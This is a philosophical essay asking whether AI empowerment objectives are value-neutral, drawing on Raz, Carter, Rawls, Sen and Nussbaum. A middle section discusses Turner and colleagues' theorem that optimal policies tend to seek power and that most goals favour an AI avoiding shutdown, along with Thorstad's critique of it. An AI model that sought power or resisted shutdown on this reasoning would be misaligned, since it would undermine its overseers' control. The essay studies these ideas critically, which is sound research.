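Raz invented two characters in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to show that choosing constantly does not make a person autonomous. The man in the pit has enough food but hardly any room to move, and can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The hounded woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so everything she does has to be aimed at staying alive. Both could still score well if we only counted their options. If the man decides once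 an hour whether to scratch his ear, and we record each decision, he has 2²⁴ possible ways to spend a day, or 24 bits, while someone choosing among four careers has 2 bits.

Raz's remedy was a range of both important and minor options. He also believed that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good options. Others who care about the quality of options disagree. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds the claim too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options for their range to be adequate. Anyone who tries to improve on the count by excluding worthless options has to take a side in this dispute.

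Counting options also leaves out why an option is missing. Barberà and his co-authors imagine a person who cannot become a footballer. In one case the state bars black people from playing, and in the other he has a physical disability. The same careers remain open to him in both cases, but he may lose more freedom in the first.

### Slicing an apple

Empowerment follows Pattanaik and Xu's rule whenever actions have reliable results. It then equals log₂ n bits, where n is the number of distinguishable outcomes. Because log₂ n rises with n, ranking people by empowerment gives the same order as counting their outcomes. A set of three terrible options and a set of three excellent ones tie again, at 1.58 bits each.

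Pattanaik and Xu took the list of options as given, but the designer of an AI system has to decide which states of the world count as different outcomes.

The AI safety researcher Sam Brown illustrates this with an apple on a table. If an assistant cuts the apple into eighths, the person has more things to pick up, but she can no longer choose between a whole apple and a sliced one. Has the assistant raised or lowered her empowerment?

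Suppose the person has a knife. At each step she can wait, slice the apple if it is whole and on the table, pick something up, or put down what she is holding. She can hold only one thing at a time. If the apple starts whole on the table, one step can leave it there, put it in her hand or slice it, which makes three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If the assistant has sliced it into eight, she can leave all the slices on the table or pick up any one of them, which makes nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. Slicing the apple therefore doubles her empowerment.

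This calculation treats the eight slices as different from one another. If the description records only whether she is holding a slice, not which one, the sliced apple gives her two outcomes, or 1 bit. Slicing the apple then lowers her empowerment, and the only difference between the two calculations is the description.

| | Whole apple | Apple already sliced | Effect of slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
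| One step, slices count as different | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 9 outcomes, 3.17 bits | Raises empowerment |
| One step, slices count as the same | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | Lowers empowerment |
| Two steps, slices count as different | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits | 9 outcomes, 3.17 bits | Lowers empowerment |
| Two steps, slices count as the same | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | Lowers empowerment |

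The time horizon can also reverse the answer. With two steps, the woman has time to slice the apple herself and then pick up a slice. She can therefore reach all nine outcomes that the sliced apple offers, as well as the two in which it is still whole. An assistant that counts the slices separately will therefore cut the apple if it looks one step ahead, but leave it alone if it looks two steps ahead.

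Whether to divide a family farm among eight heirs might matter much more than a choice about an apple. Division gives each heir a plot to sell, build on or plant as they like. It also ends the possibility of handing on the whole farm, perhaps permanently. An assistant that counts options over a short horizon, using a detailed list of plots, would recommend division. An heir who wants to keep the farm together could reasonably object to both the horizon and the list.

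A longer horizon can also favour change. Medical school fills a student's days for years and then opens new careers to her, so it may reduce her options over one year and increase them over fifteen. A designer could match the horizon to the number of years a person expects to live. But this would still suit people who plan for old age better than those who live from week to week or those who care mostly about what happens after their death.

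### Measuring freedom by physical change

The philosopher Ian Carter believes we can measure a person's overall freedom without ranking her options. As Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion, from the value of being free whatever one does with that freedom. He holds that this second value depends on how much freedom a person has. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (Carter, 2004), he also argues that freedom differs from freedom of choice, and that confusing the two causes many of the puzzles about Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. Someone who can only walk home is free to walk, even though she has no choice about how to get there.

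Carter still needs a unit to count in, and lists of actions do not supply one. Hillel Steiner, another philosopher of freedom, proposed measuring a person's freedom by dividing the number of listed actions she is free to do by the total number on the list. Suppose the list has 40 actions and the state forbids only one of them, worship. Her freedom is then 39/40, or 97.5%. If we replace "worship" with ten separate acts, such as praying, baptising and walking in a procession, her freedom falls to 39/49, or about 80%, even though the law has not changed.

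Carter's answer is to measure freedom by the amount of physical change a person can make to her surroundings. This is meant to deal with near-duplicates without judging which differences matter. If a shop already sells one washing powder, a second brand adds little beyond the action of taking it off the shelf, because the customer could already wash her clothes. But Garnett reports that the philosopher Matthew Kramer found a problem with Carter's formula. It counts combinations of actions, so it counts washing clothes once with each brand. Carter accepted the objection and said the fault was in his formula.

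Even a corrected formula would miss some differences people care about. Garnett compares two restaurants, one with fifty different kinds of wine and the other with fifty merlots. The first list is much more varied, although drinking from either has about the same physical effects. Similarly, kneeling to pray and kneeling to look for a dropped coin are almost the same movement, so a law against kneeling in prayer would barely reduce the physical changes people can make.

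The economist Robert Sugden asks why physics should have this privilege, when a biologist or an artist would describe change differently. Carter replies by distinguishing value-neutrality from value-independence. He concedes that his measure depends on values, because he defends it by appeal to autonomy and progress, as John Stuart Mill might have done. But he maintains that it is value-neutral, since it doesn't imply that any one ethical outlook is better than its rivals. Garnett largely supports him, arguing that if we know why we value opportunity, we can use those reasons to choose among measures of it.

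I think this defence succeeds, but only for the numbers that the measure produces, which rank no religion above another. The reasons for using the measure still involve a value judgement, and a monk who sees no particular merit in autonomy or progress has no reason to measure his freedom in metres and kilograms.

### Counting kinds of option

Another way to handle the two cars is to count kinds of options instead of individual options. Pattanaik and Xu took this approach in 2000. As Ryan describes it, they sort the options into as few groups as possible, so that all the members of a group are similar to one another, and then count the groups. Two cars and a train make two groups. Van Hees objects that options can differ by degrees, which this count ignores. A blue train and a red bus make two groups, but so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, which have far less in common.

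He therefore tried replacing the yes-or-no judgement of similarity with a distance between options, and kept running into contradictions. One arises with holidays that differ only in length. Suppose a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. By the first axiom, a one-week holiday and a four-week holiday, each on its own, offer equal freedom. If we add a three-week holiday to both, it is two weeks from the one-week holiday but only one week from the four-week holiday, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. If we then add a two-week holiday to both, it is one week from the nearest option in either set, so the ranking stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the furthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

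Better mathematics may avoid these contradictions, but someone must still decide which options are similar. Garnett borrows an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that a person who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than one who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. We agree because we sort careers by what people do in them. If we sorted them by first letter, pitcher and poet would count as similar.

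Judgements of variety therefore depend on human interests, although they are often less controversial than judgements of worth. In another of Garnett's examples, two people can agree that a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives, while disagreeing about which choice is more valuable. Variety also protects against mistakes. Someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, and turns out to be wrong, will be glad of a train but not of a red car. An assistant that is unsure what people want therefore has a strong reason to favour variety.

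Garnett's own proposal combines the number of options, their variety and the value of particular ones. He says that how much each should count depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which is a matter for philosophical debate. In an AI system, these weights would be normative parameters that someone would have to set before the debate was settled.

### Asking what people might want

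Foster offers a more sympathetic reading of the plain count, as the best we can do when we know nothing about the quality of the options. Suppose every possible order of preference is equally likely. No option is then more likely than another to be the person's favourite, so the expected rank of the best option in a set depends only on how many options it has. This fits the case for empowerment well, since its defenders start from ignorance of what people want. But it also means assuming that a person is as likely to want to hop home as to walk, and we know that this is false. (Giving all possible goals equal weight raises the same difficulty.)

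Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed a middle way in 1982, eight years before Pattanaik and Xu's paper. They count an option as significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if no reasonable person would rather hop than walk, permission to hop adds nothing to the freedom of someone who may already walk.

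Barberà and his co-authors show that these two principles conflict with the first axiom. Walking is a significant addition to hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Hopping is an insignificant addition to walking, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. But {walk} ~ {hop} by the first axiom, so {walk, hop} offers both more freedom than {hop} and the same amount. Anyone who keeps the two principles must therefore accept that some single options offer more freedom than others, as Sen had argued.

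It also matters who counts as reasonable. Some pilgrims at the Portuguese shrine of Fátima approach it on their knees, though they could walk. A designer who had never heard of the practice might dismiss it as unreasonable, along with hopping. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reports that no definition of a reasonable preference is generally accepted. Using a person's actual preferences avoids that problem but creates another. In her example, Bob wants to be a doctor until a government closes the medical schools, then comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom by whether he can have his favourite career, it recovers once he prefers farming. Costella thinks actual preferences can still work if we use them to identify which options help a person express herself. But self-expression is also a value, and people who put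 obedience or humility first may not share it.

### Letting a model draw the distinctions

An engineer may reply that nobody needs to list the states by hand. A machine-learning model can learn from large amounts of data how the world varies, and the system can treat two states as different whenever the model represents them differently. This removes an arbitrary decision by one designer and would probably work better than a grid or a hand-written list.

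The distinctions the model learns still depend on its training data and task. A model trained to predict images will distinguish a red car from a blue one, because the colour changes many pixels. It may not distinguish kosher meat from other meat that looks the same, though an observant Jew may eat only the kosher meat. An assistant that relied on this model could replace a town's only kosher butcher with a second ordinary one and register no loss of options. Training on text would help, since people write about kosher food. But the model would then learn the distinctions people write about most, so how well it served a small community would depend on how often other people mentioned that community.

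The engineer could go further and learn from each person which differences matter to them. This is the most promising version of the reply, because it requires less than a full account of the person's preferences. An assistant can learn that a man distinguishes kosher meat from other meat without learning which he will buy. But it still needs data about what he cares about, so the engineer can no longer claim that the objective works without such information. Observing what he can tell apart would not be enough, since a person can tell identical cans of Coke apart by their positions in a fridge. Garnett grants that a fridge with five hundred of these cans offers a greater quantity of liberty than one with fifty, but thinks any preference for it would be minimal at best.

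Sugden argues that any measure of opportunity depends on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose, so it is biased against originality. Better data would not solve this problem. A list of careers from 1880, for example, would not have included directing films. Garnett answers that an imperfect measure can still be the best one available, given our reasons for valuing opportunity. That answer is reasonable for a government that consults the measure along with other evidence. But an AI system that maximises the measure will give up any possibility its model does not represent in exchange for a small gain in one it does represent.

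## Rawls's primary goods: means that every plan of life is said to need

A designer who gives up on listing every outcome could instead give people a few things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, liberty and education. The designer then doesn't have to decide whether two cars count as one option or two. Rawls proposed such a list in 1971. His primary goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions people need to respect themselves.

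In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, rev. ed. 1999), Rawls looks for a way to compare people's shares that citizens with different religions and ambitions could all accept. They would never agree on how to compare their happiness, let alone the worth of their plans, so he compares their situations only by the things he assumes they all normally need. Defenders of an empowerment objective also assume that some means serve nearly every end.

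### What a rational person wants whatever else she wants

Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or aims. This "veil of ignorance" stops a rich man from arguing for low taxes because he is rich. But people who do not know what they want cannot tell which society would suit them. Rawls therefore let them know that more primary goods will serve their aims better than fewer, whatever those aims turn out to be. In a later preface, he wrote that the first edition had described the goods as "things that rational persons want whatever else they want".

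He defended this claim with what he called a thin theory of the good, which holds that a thing is good for a person if it is rational for her to want it, given her plan of life. A plan is rational if it uses effective means, achieves more of her aims rather than fewer, and is the one she would choose after careful thought with full knowledge of the facts. The theory is thin because it does not rank plans that meet these conditions. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on trimmed lawns, and he accepted that, on this theory, counting grass is good for him. Even this man needs an income, which he earns by solving hard mathematical problems, and the freedom to walk into a park.

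Rawls's account of rational planning also includes a principle of postponement, under which a sensible plan, other things equal, leaves decisions open until the relevant facts are clear. This resembles the case for preserving a person's options when an assistant doesn't know what she wants. Rawls also considered people who turn out to want less wealth, perhaps for religious reasons, and replied that nobody forces them to accept a larger share.

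Rawls set rules for distributing primary goods and never proposed producing as many of them as possible. The basic liberties come first, so a government may not trade them for wealth, and inequalities of income are just only if they improve the position of the worst off. An AI system that only adds up options has no such order of priority.

### Lives that the list does not suit

Critics soon found people whom the list does not suit. Adina Schwartz (1973), in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, described a socialist who believes, following the young Marx, that people fulfil themselves through their work. He wants only enough income to live on. He could decline a higher income, but he would still live among people who organise their lives around getting one, and that would make the life he believes in harder to lead.

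Thomas Nagel made a similar objection in his review *Rawls on Justice* (1973). He argued that primary goods help people who can carry out their plans as individuals, but are less useful to someone who believes a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop the higher human capacities. Nagel concluded that Rawls's choosers start out with a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best thing for a person is to follow her own path without interference.

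Suppose a hundred households want their village to rest on Sundays. An assistant gives each household a car, and thirty households begin to spend Sundays at a shopping centre. Every household can now reach more places. The seventy that stay at home have lost the shared day of rest, but no household could have secured it alone, even before the cars came. A measure of what each household can achieve by its own actions therefore records a gain and no loss.

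Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why Rawls could not ignore such cases. Behind the veil, everyone has the same information and the same wish for more primary goods, so Rawls can let one person, picked at random, choose for everyone. This works only if the goods are neutral between the plans people turn out to have. If money is much more useful to a stockbroker than to a monk, then principles that secure money for both are not equally good for both, though neither could have known to object behind the veil. Kis concludes that Rawls's contract needs neutral primary goods and cannot supply them, and he suspects that any contract based on this sort of consensus has the same problem. An AI assistant that uses one goal set for all its users also treats the stockbroker and the monk as interchangeable.

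### Churches need money too

Rawls replied to Schwartz and Nagel in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). By wealth he meant command over the means of meeting human needs and interests, which is different from being rich. He argued that churches and universities need it as much as stockbrokers do, and that people with communal ideals are free to form communities and pool their shares. He added that justice requires fairness to persons, not to their conceptions of the good.

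This answer works well for the monk, whose monastery needs a roof, but less well for Schwartz's socialist, who needs his neighbours to live differently. Rawls wrote of such cases that if a way of life cannot keep its followers under equal freedom and mutual tolerance, we must question whether we should regret its passing. That is a judgement about ways of life, and a follower of one that is dying out could reasonably reject it. By 1993 Rawls had softened it, agreeing with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that every social world excludes some ways of life, including some worthwhile ones.

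Allen Buchanan offered a different defence in *Revisability and Rational Choice* (1975). People can be wrong about what is good for them, so a rational person will want to be able to examine her plan and change it. Primary goods help her do this as well as carry out her current plan. For example, even a contented monk may lose his faith, and an education and some savings would then help him start a different life.

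Buchanan's argument explains why a person might want means that her present plan does not require, and it is the best support for an assistant that keeps unused options open. But not everyone gives the ability to revise one's plan as much weight as Buchanan does. Suppose a novice monk thinks that he has a 10% chance of losing his faith, and that keeping a career and a bank account in reserve would raise the chance to 30%. The reserve would help him if he left, but it would also triple the risk of what he now fears most. Buchanan would have to persuade him that if he did lose his faith, he might be right.

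In his 1989 article, Kymlicka adds that Rawls's scheme doesn't require people to spend their shares on private consumption. He also argues that Rawls defended neutrality of justification, not neutrality of effects. If he is right, Schwartz and Nagel have shown that primary goods have unequal effects, which Rawls never denied.

The distinction does not fully protect the 1971 argument, because Rawls justified his choice of these goods with the factual claim that they are useful whatever a person's plan. Evidence that they help some plans much more than others counts against that claim, so it weakens the justification as well as revealing uneven effects. The same is true of empowerment when its defenders justify it by saying that options help everyone.

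### From what people want to what citizens need

In a preface written in 1990, Rawls admits that the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* left it unclear whether what counts as a primary good depends on human psychology alone or also on "a moral conception of the person that embodies a certain ideal". He decided in favour of the second view.

According to this ideal, citizens are free and equal and have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Citizens have a higher-order interest in developing and using both powers, and primary goods are what they need for doing so and for cooperating with one another over a complete life. Rawls now contrasted these needs with people's preferences and desires. (Amartya Sen objected that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods.)

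Rawls set out the context for the new justification in *Political Liberalism* (1993). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains, he had come to regard disagreement between reasonable religious and philosophical doctrines as effectively permanent in modern societies. He therefore offered his ideal of the citizen as a political one, which concerns what people owe one another when they share a state and leaves open what makes a life go well. A monk can believe that obedience is the highest virtue and still accept that the state must give him, as a citizen, the freedom to leave his order.

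The change makes the argument harder to refute. A rational person with no use for wealth was a counterexample to the 1971 version, but he isn't one to the revised version, which is about what he needs as a citizen, regardless of what he wants. But the argument now rests openly on a value premise. People who reject the ideal of free and equal citizens, or who don't think the power to revise one's beliefs deserves special protection, have no reason to accept the list of primary goods. Rawls could still claim neutrality of justification, since his premise does not rank the lives that citizens lead, but he could not claim, and did not try to claim, that his theory contained no values.

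Applied to an AI system, this argument supports a more modest aim than maximising options. Rawls was writing about the main institutions of society, which people cannot avoid and which shape their lives from birth. Those institutions must protect the monk's freedom to leave his order, but it does not follow that anyone should keep offering him alternatives. On Rawls's later reasoning, an AI assistant should never help to take away a citizen's basic liberties, but how many further options it should give her depends on matters that his theory leaves to her.

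### A theorem about "most" goals

AI researchers have tried to prove something like Rawls's 1971 claim that every plan of life needs certain means. Cannell's case for empowerment relies on the idea that nearly all goals require first gaining power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem on the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They were concerned that AI systems might seek power for themselves, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a goal.

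They describe the world as a finite set of states between which an agent can move. A reward function gives each state a number, which says how good it is for the agent to be there, and so it represents a goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. An agent's power in a state s is then, roughly, how well it could do from there on average, across many possible goals:

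POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

This measure captures some kinds of control that empowerment misses. For example, suppose a traveller can have lunch in either of two towns and spend the night in either of two others. In one country, each lunch town has a road to only one of the night towns. In another, each has roads to both. She has two options for lunch and two for the night in both countries, so her empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But she can choose the two independently only in the second country, and for most goals her POWER is at least as high there as in the first. However,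 calculating POWER requires first deciding which goals to average over and how much weight to give each.

Turner and colleagues try to avoid that decision by proving a result about "most" goals. Suppose a young man must choose between two one-way roads. The left road leads to a monastery, and the right road leads to a town where he can become a baker or a clerk. There are six ways to assign three different values, say 9, 5 and 1, to the three outcomes. The 9 falls on the monastery in two of them and on one of the jobs in four, so the right road leads to the best outcome two times in three.

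The general theorem works in the same way. A larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one if exchanging the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. In the example, exchanging the monastery with the bakery does this. Whenever the smaller set is better for a goal, the same exchange produces a goal for which the larger set is better. So among all the rearrangements of a goal, the larger set is better for at least as many as the smaller set is. Turner and colleagues use this to prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER. They also prove that when two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot reach any other way, the action that keeps more options open tends to be best.

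The result applies to many situations. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions are unrelated to the usual score, but most of them still favour staying alive, because a dead player can reach only one final screen.

Even so, the choice that keeps the most options open isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a case where seeking power is a detour, much like the following choice between schools. A general college leads to three professions, and a training school leads sooner to two of the three. Let the value of each profession to a student be a random number between 0 and 1. Her best available profession is worth 3/4 on average if she goes to the college, and 2/3 if she goes to the training school. But two times in three, the best of the three professions for her is one she could enter sooner from the training school.

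### When the left road matters more

Suppose we know that there is an 80% chance that the monastery is the only place where the young man could be happy, a 10% chance that the bakery is, and a 10% chance that the clerk's office is. The left road, which leads to the monastery, then gives him an 80% chance of the best outcome.

The theorem remains true. It compares all the ways of rearranging these chances among the three outcomes, and in most of them the right road wins:

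| Outcome that receives the 80% | Chance that the best outcome is on the left | Chance that it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 80% | 20% |
| Bakery | 10% | 90% |
| Clerk's office | 10% | 90% |

The right road is better in two of the three rows, but not in the first, which describes the young man's situation. An assistant that chose by counting rows would still send him to town.

When Turner and colleagues say "most", they give every rearrangement equal weight, but they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. They also point out that AI designers usually try to specify a good goal, so one would not naturally expect the goal to be arbitrary.

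Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose he meets an old lady at a crossing, and he assigns a value of 1 to helping her and −100 to robbing her. If we swap the two numbers, he would rather rob her. Thorstad denies that he could easily have had those preferences. Adding blackmail and murder to the available crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him any likelier to have preferred crime. Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, but the reasoning also applies to human goals, since a man who has prayed daily since childhood, for example, did not acquire his goals at random.

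A defender of empowerment can reply that the equal weights represent the assistant's ignorance, not how the man came by his goals. That reply is fair when the assistant knows nothing about him. But equal weights, like a count of options, depend on how we divide up the outcomes.

In Turner and colleagues' examples, shutting down an AI system puts it in a single state that it can never leave, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown. To show the difficulty, Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system does things like counting sheep. The system can move freely within Dreamland but cannot leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. Accepting this result means that a supposedly grave danger has an easy remedy. One could instead object that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting,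 but this implies that the number of states was already a poor guide to what agents would favour.

We can add outcomes to the monastery in the same way, by describing it in more detail. If it has a garden, a library, a kitchen and a workshop, and we count a life in each as a separate outcome, the left road has four outcomes and the right road still has two. With equal weights, the best outcome is on the left two times in three.

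Finding a thing useful is also not the same as wanting it. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The monk is a more extreme case. He may agree that money would help him travel to Rome and repair the chapel, and still refuse it because poverty is one of his aims.

### Empowerment and average reward

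Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns POWER, which is already an average over goals. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a result about effective empowerment, the variant that Ellis and colleagues later used for their coding assistant. They describe it as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

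E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments counting for less. J is the reward she obtains on average across possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant, about 2.718. β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. If β is 5, she will choose an action worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time.

The inequality gives J a minimum. With β at 5, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and raising empowerment to 1 guarantees at least 0.54. But if the person was already averaging 0.6, which is above both minimums, her average could fall while her empowerment quadrupled.

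The proof assumes that, over a very long horizon, a person's future depends on her goal and no longer on her present state or her next action. Her action therefore can't give us more information about her future than it gives us about her goal. It gives us a lot of information about her goal only if she chooses very differently from someone acting at random. A person who follows the rule for β does this only when some of her actions are worth much more to her than others, and the proof derives the minimum for her reward from this condition.

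The argument assumes that the horizon is long enough, that the person chooses according to the rule for β, and that every state can be reached given unlimited time. The rule for β allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a job will take. The assumption that every state can be reached is reasonable for someone moving around a kitchen, but a man who has died can no longer choose the bakery. In the proof, the long-run future does not depend on today's choice, so the proof does not cover the irreversible decisions that people find hardest.

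The remaining assumption is that goals are drawn evenly from all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states. Each draw is like breaking a stick at random places and giving one piece to each state. Every state is equally likely to get the longest piece, so the states have equal weights, as in the fork. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also works for other distributions of goals, but that it then needs a correction term to favour the states that people are likelier to want. Calculating that correction requires some knowledge of what people want.

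Their experiments show that the method can help with a goal it was not given. In the video game Overcooked, an assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook, a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with the empowerment assistant, 69.3 with an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 with one designed to infer the cook's reward. The team also scored highest with the empowerment assistant in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. In one of them, the assistant put its onion in the pot the cook had just started to fill, although another pot was nearly full.

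But every cook in Overcooked wants to serve dishes, so we cannot tell from the scores how the assistant would treat cooks with different aims. Myers and colleagues themselves name having a child as a goal that the assistant might serve badly. They note that a family with a child has far fewer choices of holiday, and they do not want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

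### Choosing the weights

The phrase "most goals" has no meaning until someone gives the goals weights, and choosing those weights is a value judgment whenever helping with one goal hinders another. Equal weights are harder to defend as the neutral choice because there is no one correct list of outcomes. The monastery, for example, counts as one outcome or four depending on who describes it.

A designer could instead weight goals by how many people hold them. This has a democratic appeal and would serve more people well than an even draw, but it would serve people with unusual aims worst. If nine in ten young men in a region want to work in town, the assistant will start by pointing the tenth towards town as well. The weights would also reflect whatever has shaped people's wants so far. For example, some people never thought of a job because nobody like them had held it. The designer would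 also need data about people's preferences.

Learning the weights from each user would be fairer to the tenth man, but the assistant would again have to infer what people want. This might still be an improvement, since rough odds are easier to learn than a full set of preferences, and a system that remains unsure can hedge.

Rawls's later work suggests giving weight to what people need as citizens instead of what they are likely to want. Freedom of conscience would then count heavily, while the option of a fifth brand of washing powder would count for almost nothing. A developer who took this approach would have to publicly defend an ideal of citizenship to users in countries where many people do not share it.

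In some cases no weights are necessary. If an assistant can open the road to town while leaving the monastery as good as it was, the young man does at least as well as before, whatever his goal is. Schwartz and Nagel would ask how often that happens. A new road out of a village adds options for every family, but if enough families leave, the school closes and those who wanted to stay have to go too.

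## Sen and Nussbaum on capabilities: an open statement of what matters

Sen argued against Rawls that primary goods matter only because of what people can do with them, and that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. He therefore proposed comparing people by what they are actually able to do and be. This capabilities approach resembles an empowerment objective, which is also concerned with the outcomes people can reach rather than what they own. But Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach further, openly hold that some freedoms matter more than others.

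### Why equal shares are not equal freedom

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what a society that values equality should equalize. He tested three answers against the case of a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction as another person from any given income.

Suppose the two share an income of 100, and satisfaction rises with the square root of income. A utilitarian would maximize total satisfaction by giving the disabled man 20 and the other person 80. The disabled man would then have less money and also get less satisfaction from any given amount. A rule of equal satisfaction would give him 80 and the other person 20. Rawls's rule for sharing primary goods counts only the goods each person has, so the man's disability makes no difference and they get 50 each.

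Equal satisfaction seems to serve the man best, but it entitles him to extra help only if he is less satisfied than others. Sen supposed that he is cheerful, perhaps because rainbows delight him or because he expects a reward in the afterlife. If he is as satisfied as anyone else, he has no claim to extra help under that rule, although he still can't get about. Sen concluded that the case for helping him must rest on what he is unable to do. He called the relevant freedoms basic capabilities, and his examples were moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community.

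In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) retells the case with a person in a wheelchair, who needs more resources than other people to get around equally well. She adds that the obstacle is often social. For example, where tradition discourages girls from going to school, teaching girls to read usually costs more than teaching boys.

The capability approach distinguishes a functioning, which is something a person does or is, from a capability, which is the real freedom to achieve it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, illustrate this with a standard example. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, so they have the same functioning, but only the first could eat. Whether a thing gives someone a capability depends on their circumstances. A bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, where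 there are cycle paths, but may be useless in a desert.

Empowerment handles these cases well. It depends on the outcomes a person can bring about, so a free bus pass adds nothing to the empowerment of a man who cannot climb onto the bus. His cheerfulness does not count against him, because the formula does not include mood. The person who is fasting has more empowerment than the one who is starving, because the person fasting can choose to eat.

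The two approaches differ on which outcomes count. Suppose an assistant can give a housebound man either a television with 512 channels or a ramp that lets him reach any of 16 places. The television gives him up to 9 bits of empowerment and the ramp gives him 4, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the television. Sen would choose the ramp, because he regards moving about as a basic capability and changing channels as trivial.

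### Ten capabilities, or none in particular

Sen has never settled on a list of capabilities. In 1979 he expected their weights to vary with the culture of each society. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he explains that people use the approach for different purposes, from measuring poverty to assessing human rights, and argues that the public should select and weigh the capabilities for each purpose through discussion. He opposed a fixed and final list, which he thought would be a "mausoleum".

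Nussbaum does offer a list. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that it requires ten central capabilities:

1. life of a normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes free movement and safety from assault
4. senses, imagination and thought, which an adequate education develops
5. emotions, including attachments to other people
6. practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and plan one's life
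7. affiliation with others, and the social bases of self-respect
8. living with concern for animals, plants and nature
9. play
10. control over one's environment, both political (such as voting) and material (such as holding property)

Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just, however rich, if it fails to bring every citizen up to some threshold in each capability on her list. A government may not neglect one capability to promote another, although it may have to set temporary priorities. She considers the list open to revision and leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislature and courts.

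Nussbaum's main complaint about Sen is that he came to treat freedom in general as good. She doubts that promoting freedom is a coherent project, since some freedoms limit others. The freedom of rich people to make large political donations reduces the worth of everyone else's vote, and the freedom of businesses to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are simply bad, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself but that people can use it badly, much as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum found this absurd in cases where the freedom is defined partly by the injustice.

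She also argues that what people would pay for a freedom is a poor guide to its importance. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote. She regards voting as a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet as a minor freedom.

Empowerment is an even worse guide here. In an election with a million voters, one ballot almost never changes the winner, so taking away a citizen's vote reduces her influence over who governs by far less than a thousandth of a bit. A motorcyclist who chooses each morning whether to wear a helmet has a full bit of influence over that outcome. The designer could count the act of voting as an outcome in itself, whoever wins, but would need a reason to single it out, and the natural reason is that voting matters.

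Sen can reply to Nussbaum that a philosopher has no authority to settle such questions for everyone. Nussbaum answers that philosophical arguments are part of the public discussion, as the speeches of Gandhi and Martin Luther King were before most people agreed with them. Leaving the list to each country also puts women at particular risk, because many traditional ideas of justice treat them as second-class citizens.

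Sen's method has its own value premises. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen assumes that public deliberation is valuable without having reached that conclusion through public deliberation. People who think scripture or the elders should decide what matters have grounds to object before the discussion starts.

### Enough freedom or as much as possible

An empowerment objective gives different answers to the questions on which Sen and Nussbaum disagree:

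| | Empowerment objective | Sen | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which freedoms count? | Every outcome that the system's model distinguishes | Those that people have reason to value | Ten central capabilities |
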